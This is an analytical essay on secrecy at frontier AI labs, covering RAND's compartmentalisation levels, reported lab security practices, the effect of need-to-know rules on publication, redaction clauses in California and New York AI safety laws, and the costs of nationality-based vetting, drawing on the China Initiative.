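AI differs from fission in one way that strengthens the case for secrecy and another that weakens it. The Soviet Union needed four years and a vast mining operation to use Fuchs's design, whereas a Chinese lab with enough chips could try a stolen training method within days, so theft can benefit a rival much sooner in AI. But many companies do similar AI research and sell the results, so rivals can see what works and often find the method themselves. We therefore can't infer how long an AI secret will last from America's lead of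 three or four years in nuclear weapons.

Szilard's first scheme would be even more likely to fail in AI research. In 1939 nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor's office, only a few groups could do the key experiments, and world war was approaching, yet one refusal still defeated the plan. AI researchers can post papers online without an editor's approval, and their employers compete for customers. A lab can keep a method secret if it alone has discovered it, but once several labs know the method, each depends on the others not to disclose it.

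The graphite result worked well as a secret because nothing outside the laboratory revealed it. German physicists had to make a difficult measurement themselves, and they got it wrong. The closest equivalent in AI may be a lab's knowledge of which expensive experiments failed, or why a promising method stops working at large scale, since customers can't see this in a finished model. A new ability stops being secret once a lab sells it, as the existence of the atomic bomb did when the United States used it on Hiroshima.

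Fuchs had legitimate access to the Manhattan Project secrets he stole. Compartmentalization can reduce the number of people who know a method, but it can't protect the method from them. The project had military police, censored mail and a war to motivate its staff, while AI companies have much less control over their employees.

The East German result probably applies to AI in its broad pattern but not in its size. Chinese AI labs are much closer to the frontier than East German industry was, so they should be better at using what they steal but also need it less. Glitz and Meyersson measured productivity over two decades, so their study doesn't show how much a few months' head start matters in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

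Gross's finding that secrecy reduces later invention should hold for AI too, because researchers can't build on a method they have never seen. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, made the same point about nuclear science in September 1945, when he warned President Truman that any secrecy strict enough to work against Russia would also shut out "the major portion of American scientists" (Grace, *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*).

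The shift of companies away from secret fields is less relevant to a lab that chooses secrecy for itself. The lab can still sell products that use the secret method, so it has good reason to continue the research. A company under a government secrecy order might not be able to sell such products and could decide to work on something else. Applying the Invention Secrecy Act to AI, which Barnett and Scher suggested studying, would carry that risk.

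Even the military planners expected most wartime secrecy restrictions to end soon after the war. APS News (2024) describes a 1946 statement in which the army proposed releasing research "where this can be done without endangering our national security". Much nuclear information stayed secret anyway. An AI lab that withholds a method for security reasons could follow Breit's example by recording the date of the discovery and setting a time to publish it. The lab would give up little by publishing it later, because most training methods lose their value within a few years.

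## Whether need-to-know rules reduce public disclosure

Need-to-know rules probably reduce public disclosure to some extent, but no study seems to have measured how much. The leading American labs have tightened both these rules and their publication policies since 2023. But labs had stopped publishing their best methods before most of them are known to have had serious internal barriers, so defense against spies doesn't explain the decline in disclosure well.

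### RAND's compartment ladder

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments stricter at each step from level 2 to level 5. They illustrate this with Dr. Chen, the fictional researcher who asked about FrontierOrg's cheap training recipe. She helps choose training data, so she needs to know how the data mix affects the recipe's efficiency, but not how the recipe works.

| Level | Separation between teams | How Dr. Chen gets an answer | What she receives |
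|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | She opens the training team's files herself | The whole recipe |
| 2 | Informal need-to-know | Her manager asks the head of the training team | A summary of how efficiency varies with the data |
| 3 | Named compartments, enforced by software | The compartment's owner authorises a transfer, a cleared researcher writes a summary, and a monitoring system flags it | A summary without the recipe's techniques or settings |
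| 4 | Separate encryption keys | Two people approve the transfer, and several supervise it | A similar summary, marked so that the lab can trace a leak |
| 5 | Separate buildings and staff | An administrative office passes on her request, two researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it over by hand | A similar summary, from people whose names she doesn't know |

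Level 2 depends on managers' judgement and on a culture where people expect to justify wider sharing. At level 3, the lab gives each compartment a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents, such as ALPINE for the training team and SUMMIT for the data team. Staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment they enter. At level 4, an intruder who controlled every SUMMIT server still couldn't read ALPINE's files. Software also tracks copied information, so if someone writes a document that draws on ALPINE's summary, the summary's export limits apply to that document too.

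Reviews of papers, blog posts and social media profiles begin only at level 4, and cover only material that might touch on sensitive insights. Even at level 1, researchers sign agreements covering insights and related test results, so they can't publish whatever they like. But the company can give them permission, and the first three levels include no instruction to refuse. At level 2, the lab should also design its public products so that their outputs and error messages don't reveal how sensitive methods work.

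Level 5 comes close to a ban on publication, because staff may not discuss a protected insight outside approved secure areas. The lab would have to remove the protection before it could publish the insight.

### What the labs do

Anthropic was already limiting who knew about its compute multipliers in August 2023, when Amodei described the practice. In 2024, OpenAI went further with o1, code-named Strawberry. According to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, which drew on a July 2025 *Financial Times* investigation, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office. City AM called the system "information tenting" and reported that it separated even senior staff by project.

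Most descriptions of the other labs' rules date from the autumn of 2026. In October, The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Anthropic required several employees to authorise access to core datasets. It added that Google had used an AI system called Facade since 2018 to look for suspicious patterns in employees' actions and the documents they opened. Top labs also made staff use privacy screens on public transport and wipe whiteboards so that cleaners couldn't read them.

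In November, Constantin relayed a *Financial Times* account of the labs' offices. OpenAI had "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and kept private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupied a building in Menlo Park that other employees could not enter, and even senior vice-presidents needed approval to visit. Anthropic had recruited people from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles watching the company's own staff.

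Much of this information comes from unnamed sources, because labs rarely publish their access rules. The rules don't match any single RAND security level. OpenAI's clearance for individual projects resembles the authorisation lists at level 3, while a closed building is a small part of what level 5 requires.

None of these measures determines what a lab may publish. Google had been using Facade for four years when its subsidiary DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule, one of the most valuable training insights of the past decade. A lab can therefore watch its staff for signs of theft and still publish important research.

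### Labs withheld methods first

Aschenbrenner said in June 2024 that the leading labs had already stopped publishing their advances but still had almost no internal barriers to sharing information. If he was right, need-to-know rules can't explain why the labs stopped publishing. He wanted stricter security and may have exaggerated how weak it was, but he had no obvious reason to make up the claim about publishing.

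Labs also introduced publication reviews earlier than RAND's scale would suggest. An outside estimate from 2026 puts frontier labs at about level 3, but several had already been reviewing papers more strictly than that level requires. DeepMind's paper delays, which became public in April 2025, were reportedly meant to protect its competitive position.

Meta made a similar change that autumn. Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* that the company had imposed an additional review on its Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR), which angered some of the lab's members. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* added that some employees thought the review limited their scientific freedom. LeCun, then Meta's best-known AI scientist, had considered stepping down in September, partly because the company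 had appointed another chief scientist.

Companies may also withhold research to protect their reputations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light* recalled that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, found the company's research review too harsh when he left in 2024. Former employees may remember blocked papers more vividly than approved ones. Still, a foreign lab would get little technical help from research on AI's harmful effects, so fear of spies is an unlikely reason to suppress it.

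A lab can adopt one level 4 measure for security before it has the rest, especially since reviewing papers is cheaper than building shielded rooms. But the people who described these reviews complained about business interests, embarrassment and scientific freedom, and said little about foreign spies.

### How compartments could reduce disclosure

Compartments reduce the number of people who can write a complete account of a result. Suppose Dr. Chen discovers that a new mix of data makes FrontierOrg's recipe twice as efficient. Other researchers would need the recipe to reproduce her result, but she doesn't have it. She could publish a vague paper or ask ALPINE's owner to release the details, but the owner would be taking a risk for a paper that mostly benefits Dr. Chen's career.

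The problem gets worse as a result draws on more compartments. If a full paper needs material from k of them, and each owner independently agrees to release it with probability a, the chance that all of them agree is:

aᵏ

If each compartment's owner has an 80% chance of approving publication, and the owners decide independently, a paper that draws on one compartment has an 80% chance of being approved, but a paper that draws on four has only a 41% chance. In practice the decisions wouldn't be independent, since a lab's leaders could tell all the owners to agree. The leaders would probably do that for a major announcement but not for an ordinary paper.

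Need-to-know rules also make mistakes harder to find, because fewer colleagues read each draft. If each reader has a 20% chance of noticing a particular error, 20 readers will miss it about 1% of the time, while three readers will miss it 51% of the time. A lab that can't check a result properly may be reluctant to publish it, or may publish something wrong. At level 4 the lab also plants slightly altered recipes to trace leaks, so someone who knows which version is genuine would have to check any paper that used one.

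A security reviewer has an incentive to be too cautious, because everyone can see the mistake if an approved paper helps a rival, but almost nobody will know if a blocked paper would have helped thousands of researchers. A lab could counter this by setting deadlines for decisions and letting authors appeal, or by making the reviewer identify the sensitive passage instead of rejecting the whole paper.

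Conferences pose a security risk even when the paper itself is harmless. Besides the risk that staff will say too much, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a foreign service could set up a fake conference or research collaboration to gather information. At their strictest security level, a lab may forbid some trips entirely. A researcher who stays home can still post the paper online, but outsiders lose the chance to ask in conversation which settings matter and what the researcher tried without success.

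Labs may extend this caution to outsiders they let in. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Trade secrets are valuable to American competitors as well as to foreign governments, so this doesn't show which of them the companies feared.

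### How compartments could make publishing easier

Need-to-know rules might also increase disclosure. If every employee can read every secret, any paper could contain one, and a cautious lab has to check every paper. An author who has never seen the training recipe can't reveal it, so the lab can approve that author's work more quickly.

The summaries that researchers write for other compartments could also be useful to the public. To answer Dr. Chen, ALPINE's researchers had to describe how efficiency depends on data without revealing the recipe. Nobody would have had a reason to write that summary in a lab without compartments. It already leaves out the most sensitive details, so turning it into a paper would take the lab less work.

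The effect of need-to-know rules on public disclosure depends largely on where the lab draws its boundaries. RAND's examples include separating existing capabilities from future research, and separating methods that improve AI in general from those specific to dangerous abilities. A lab that guarded only its future plans and its most dangerous methods could publish a good deal about its current products.

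The document labels that RAND proposes for level 3, such as "restricted" and "highly restricted", reflect competitive harm as well as security risks. A lab could give its highest label to a method that matters only to a competitor. If it then used the labels to decide what to publish, a commercial decision would look like a security decision.

Anthropic published its interpretability research while restricting knowledge of its compute multipliers, so a lab can have need-to-know rules and still publish. But Anthropic might have published that research even without those rules.

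### What compartments cost research

According to Maginative, some OpenAI employees found the company's restrictions almost impossible to work with, and one person told the *Financial Times*, "You either had everything or nothing." OpenAI later refined the rules. City AM also wrote that tenting had frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. These accounts don't quantify the slowdown, but o1 was still the first reasoning model of its kind, so the rules can't have severely hindered the work.

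Dr. Chen finds her answer in minutes at level 1, but at level 5 at least five people handle her question, and she has to start again if the summary leaves out something she needs. Suppose each answer takes two days and a project needs 30 of them in sequence. The delay would total two months, half of the four months by which open-weight models trailed closed ones on average in 2026. A project that needs only three answers would lose less than a week, so a lab can save a lot of time by putting people who work closely together in the same compartment.

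Separated teams also repeat each other's failures. RAND's workshop counted knowledge of what doesn't work as an important part of an insight, but staff have little reason to request a summary of an experiment they don't know about. If five teams each spend a month on the same bad idea, the lab wastes four months of work that one open discussion could have saved. A central list of failed experiments would prevent this, but it would also be a valuable target for spies.

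These costs affect publication indirectly, because a lab that discovers less has less to publish. The number of papers a lab produces in a year is:

projects completed × share written up × share approved

Suppose a lab completes 100 projects, writes up half of them and approves 80% of the drafts, so it publishes 40 papers. Need-to-know rules then reduce the number of completed projects to 90 and the share written up to 40%. The lab now publishes about 29 papers, a fall of 28%, even though its reviewers still approve 80% of drafts. Someone who only counts papers can't tell which of the three numbers changed.

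### What publication counts show

The broadest recent count comes from a study that John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues posted in July 2026. It covered all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies worth more than $1 billion) that had existed between 1998 and 2025, according to 许 (2026), *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*. The researchers counted a paper only if a company researcher was its first or corresponding author, and found 2,077. More than half of the companies had none. Together they accounted for one in every 1,000 AI papers published in 2025.

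OpenAI received nearly 40% of the citations in the sample, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers. In a *Science* article that the blog Roughly Daily quoted, Ioannidis called the lack of scientific documentation "a very weird paradox" for a field that is supposedly reshaping science.

Those figures make the companies look more secretive than they are, because Ioannidis and his colleagues didn't count blog posts or technical reports, where many AI companies describe their models and release code. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, said that what matters is whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to verify and extend its work. By that standard, a detailed blog post can be better than a vague journal article.

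The outside researchers whom 许 cited offered commercial explanations that did not involve espionage. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas pointed out that drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, while AI companies often gain little from disclosure. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta called Google's 2017 transformer paper a cautionary tale, because Google patented parts of the technology but nobody paid it for them.

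*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared generative AI research from companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025. After adjusting for authorship, it credited OpenAI with 64 papers and Anthropic with 62, or about a dozen a year each when averaged over the whole period. Anthropic was founded only in 2021, so its rate since then was slightly higher than OpenAI's. Anthropic's early need-to-know policy evidently didn't stop it from publishing about as much as its larger rival. But these totals cover the whole period, so they can't show whether either company published less after tightening its rules.

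A yearly series of publication counts would have to account for changes in database coverage. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), which tracked 25 companies, found fewer papers than expected for 2021 and 2022, partly because the database it used had lost one of its main sources in May 2021. If a database's coverage of a lab's papers drops from 90% to 70%, a lab that publishes 100 papers every year will seem to have cut its output by 22%. A researcher could mistake that apparent fall for an effect of new security rules.

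*Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) reviews earlier studies which found that companies' share of AI papers rose during the 2010s, even though companies seemed to be publishing less in other fields. Labs that publish less may therefore be behaving like other companies now that their research makes money, rather than responding to need-to-know rules.

Transparency indices score companies on a checklist of disclosures, such as training data and computing power, and can include technical reports that paper counts miss. But like a low paper count, a low score doesn't show why a company withheld information.

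### How to separate security from competition

Researchers with access to a lab's records could compare its projects before and after it introduced compartments. They would measure the share of projects that the lab described publicly within, say, a year, and calculate:

(change for projects inside compartments) − (change for similar projects outside)

Suppose the lab used to publish 40% of the projects in each group, and now publishes 10% of those inside compartments and 25% of those outside. The share published fell by 30 percentage points inside compartments and by 15 outside. The compartments would account for the extra 15 points, and competition, embarrassment or anything else that affected the whole lab would account for the rest.

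Restricted and unrestricted projects are hard to compare because labs put their most valuable projects in compartments, and those are also the ones they most want to hide from competitors. A fair test needs projects that were put in compartments for some unrelated reason, such as an office move. The recording device at OpenAI might provide one. If the company restricted every project that executives had discussed in the bugged room, researchers could compare those projects with equally valuable ones discussed elsewhere. The comparison would fail if OpenAI reacted by tightening its rules for everybody.

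Outsiders could compare topics instead, because the two motives predict different declines.

| Type of research | Example | Which motive predicts less publication |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable to customers and rival states | Cheaper training methods | Both |
| Valuable mainly to customers | Recommending products to shoppers | Competition |
| Valuable mainly to rival states | Recognising military vehicles in satellite images | Security |
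| Valuable to neither | How pupils use chatbots | Neither |

If papers on shopping disappeared while papers on military vehicles kept appearing, competition would be a better explanation than security. But frontier labs mostly work on general methods, for which both motives predict the same decline in publication.

Labs could answer much of this question themselves by recording whether reviewers delayed or rejected each draft over security, competition or reputation. They could publish the yearly totals without revealing any methods. Reviewers might describe some commercial objections as security ones because that sounds better, so an outside auditor should check a sample of the decisions.

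## What secrecy costs in oversight and staffing

Regulators and the public need to know whether a lab's models are dangerous, but a lab that hides its research from China may also hide evidence of danger. Suspicion of spying may cause foreign-born researchers to lose access to important work or leave the country. Better rules could prevent much of the harm to oversight, but the harm to staffing is harder to avoid, especially if labs restrict work by nationality.

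### What companies may black out

California and New York require the largest AI developers to publish safety documents but let them redact parts. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) puts the heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments.

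Under SB 53, a developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or "the national security of the United States". The developer must describe and justify each redaction, but only as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law gives officials no express right to read that text. The attorney general could probably obtain it in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect the company.

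The public learns even less about models that a lab uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. Lawmakers removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The summaries are now exempt from public records requests, and only officials with "a specific need to know" may read them. The drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that lawmakers also dropped a plan for yearly independent audits starting in 2030.

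New York weakened its rules in a similar way. The RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, required yearly independent audits and gave state officials access to unredacted safety plans, according to the law firm DWT's summary, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In March 2026 Hochul signed amendments that aligned the act with California's law. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's grounds for redaction and omits the audits and the guaranteed access, though it lets a new state office consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks.

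The European Union lets regulators see more than the public. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies sign voluntarily, a developer gives the EU's AI Office its unredacted safety and security framework within five business days of confirming it. The public may get only a summary that omits sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken the safeguards if published.

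It is too early to say how companies will use these clauses. New York's doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, and nobody seems to have counted the redactions made under California's. The closest known example is Anthropic's redacted Frontier Safety Roadmap, and outsiders can't check whether the company's reasons justified a particular redaction.

### The objection that secrecy shields labs

*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) criticised draft versions of these laws, and much of the criticism applies to the final ones. Almost any valuable information a company guards can count as a trade secret, perhaps even the fact that a lab is working on a certain ability. Suppose a lab invents an efficient test for dangerous abilities, and competitors could copy the test once they knew the basic idea. The lab could lawfully redact the whole test, and outsiders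 would have no way to judge whether it works.

Companies can also claim trade secrecy for information that doesn't qualify. Usually only a court case settles whether something is a trade secret, so a company that wants to hide an embarrassing passage needs only a plausible argument that it contains one.

Hattingh warned that letting companies redact generously now could also prevent stricter disclosure rules later. The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and courts treat trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court protected pesticide data that Monsanto gave a regulator under a promise of secrecy, but not data it submitted when no such promise applied. If today's laws lead AI companies to expect secrecy, they will have a better case against a future law requiring disclosure.

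Hattingh proposed barring companies from using trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, and letting the state challenge any redaction it doubted. But companies could still redact on national security grounds, so the ban would give them a new reason to describe commercial secrets as security matters. A state official would find it hard to say whether a paragraph about testing could help China. The power to challenge redactions therefore has to cover security claims too, and the people who use it need enough expertise to reject bad claims.

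Employees can reveal some of what the documents leave out. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts, including confidentiality agreements for secret projects, to stop staff who manage the risk of serious safety incidents from reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general or federal authorities. Compartmentalization can make this protection less useful, because an employee who sees only one part of a project may not realise that the whole is dangerous. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the protection.

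### What regulators and auditors could see instead

Defenders of secrecy can reply that a lab can be accountable without making its research public. Regulators or vetted auditors could read the full documents and tell the public whether the lab was following its own rules. They would often need different information than a spy would, because an auditor can usually check how dangerous a model is without learning how to train a better one.

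*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how such a system might develop. A company would submit a case that a large training run was acceptably safe, including its security plans, and independent assessors would comment on it. Later, regulators might have to approve the run. To find secret training runs, an auditor could send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an unreported run would answer too late. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was calculating.

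Showing secrets to a few more people adds some risk, but perhaps not much. Under Dean's assumption about how common spies are, adding five auditors to a group of 30 raises the chance of at least one spy from 14% to about 16%. The real increase could be larger, because an auditor who visits five labs is a better target than an employee of one. A regulator could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive documents at the lab and taking no copies away.

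The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill Senator Gounardes introduced in May, would put much of this into law. Every year, a large developer would hire an outside verifier, show it the unredacted documents, and have it assess whether the redactions were lawful. The verifier would publish a summary without trade secrets or security details. Until 2029, developers could choose any verifier as long as neither side had a financial stake in the other. After that, they would have to choose from a list accredited by the state. Developers would still pay their verifiers, which gives the verifiers a reason not to displease them, although the payment could not depend on the findings.

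| Rules | Who can read the unredacted documents | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No express right for officials | None required |
| New York's original RAISE Act | Two state agencies | Yearly audit |
| New York's amended act, from 2027 | No express right, but the state office may write rules | None required |
| New York's bill of May 2026 | Outside verifiers | Yearly review, including of redactions |
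| EU code | The AI Office | Independent evaluators test models |

The reply is therefore good in principle, but it is a weak defence of the American laws because they don't guarantee that anyone outside the company will read the redacted passages. It is a much better defence of the EU code.

Even a well-informed regulator can't fully replace public scrutiny. Citizens who can't see the evidence can't tell whether the regulator is too lenient, and a handful of auditors will miss problems that hundreds of outside researchers might find. The EU code deals with part of this by giving independent evaluators free access to a company's most capable models on the market, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Models about as safe as one already assessed are exempt. Evaluators can test how a model behaves without seeing its training recipe, and a company normally can't delay their findings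 by more than 30 business days. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly sought significant control over what evaluators publish.

### Vetting and nationality limits

Proposals to protect labs from spies range from checking individuals to excluding whole nationalities. Gekker and colleagues wanted the government to help develop vetting for people with access to sensitive AI. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include screening new staff at level 3 of their security scale. At level 4, a lab would also combine records of when staff entered buildings, where they travelled and whom they contacted, and a security team would investigate unusual patterns.

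Level 5 would limit certain insights to people cleared under "a single national clearance regime", such as that of the United States, and rule out routine sharing with foreign-national staff. American clearances are generally open only to citizens, so the rule would exclude British and Canadian researchers as well as Chinese ones. This would be especially awkward for London-based Google DeepMind. A lab could still employ foreigners on other work, but the restricted insights would be its most valuable, and ambitious researchers may not want to stay at a company where they can't work on them.

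A lab can't easily adopt a citizens-only hiring rule on its own, because American law generally forbids employers to reject permanent residents in favour of citizens unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it.

No frontier lab appears to publish the nationalities of its staff, but studies of published research suggest how many people a broad rule could affect. MacroPolo, a think tank, traced the backgrounds of researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading AI conference. Among the top fifth of AI researchers working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. These figures include university researchers, and many of the Chinese graduates have probably become American citizens. Hendrycks and colleagues put the share of Chinese nationals at most leading labs lower, at more than a tenth.

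A serious argument for paying attention to nationality is that China's government can threaten relatives who live there, and Chinese law requires citizens to assist the country's intelligence services. A nationality rule might have kept Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, away from Google's chip designs, though narrower access rules could have done the same. But a nationality rule would not have stopped the Los Alamos spies Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who were both born in New York.

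Nationality is also a crude test. In a hypothetical lab of 1,000 researchers, of whom 380 were born in China and five are spies, excluding everyone born in China would remove at least 375 honest people. If individual vetting caught four of the five spies and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else, it would exclude about 100 honest people. Nobody knows whether vetting can work that well, and security officers at Los Alamos caught no spies. But vetting could be much less accurate than its supporters hope and still exclude fewer honest people than a nationality ban.

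### What the China Initiative did

The China Initiative provides the best evidence of how suspicion can harm scientists. The Justice Department launched it in November 2018 to fight Chinese economic espionage and trade secret theft, but many of its cases against academics were about failures to disclose Chinese funding or jobs. *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 cases in 2021 and found that only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. The department ended the programme in February 2022, a month after dropping its case against the MIT engineer Gang Chen, and acknowledged that it had created a harmful perception of bias.

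*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used the affiliations on millions of scientific papers to identify scientists of Chinese descent who had started their careers in the United States and later moved abroad. Nearly 20,000 left between 2010 and 2021. Departures were about 75% higher after the initiative began, and about two-thirds of the scientists who left during that later period went to China.

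Between December 2021 and March 2022, researchers surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin in tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them. Yet 89% of the scientists surveyed wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

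The study doesn't prove that the initiative caused the whole increase. Departures were already rising before 2018, China was offering scientists better jobs, and the pandemic disrupted travel and visas. Frightened scientists may also have been more likely to answer the survey. Still, the survey asked people about their fears, and many described changing their plans because of them.

AI researchers at companies may react less strongly, since they earn far more and don't depend on federal grants. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one, so the China Initiative didn't cause a mass departure from American AI. But even a few departures can defeat the purpose of a security rule. If suspicion drove away an extra 5% of the 380 Chinese-born researchers in the imagined lab, 19 more would leave.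 If two-thirds of them went to China, about 13 would take their experience there, more than twice the number of spies the lab was trying to stop.

### Which costs better rules could reduce

A lab gains little security by keeping a safety assessment from a regulator, because a regulator rarely needs the details that would help a rival train a model. A state could therefore demand unredacted documents, check the redactions and require a public summary with little loss of security. Sharing the few documents that describe a lab's defences or reveal a valuable method would carry more risk, but officials could read those on the lab's premises.

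To lose fewer staff, labs can vet people individually, apply the strictest checks only to the small groups that know the most valuable insights, and let people appeal. They could also apply the same checks to everyone in those groups, wherever they were born, so that Chinese-born researchers would have less reason to feel singled out. Constant monitoring and travel limits would still drive some people away, however the vetting is designed.

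A rule that excludes foreigners deprives a lab of researchers, and better design can't do much to reduce that loss because exclusion is the rule's purpose. The rule might be justified to protect a few insights at a lab that already had level 5's isolated buildings and strict compartments. Today's labs are probably no higher than level 3. A lab that adopted the rule now would immediately lose some of its best researchers, and China could still get its secrets by bribing an American or breaking into the network.
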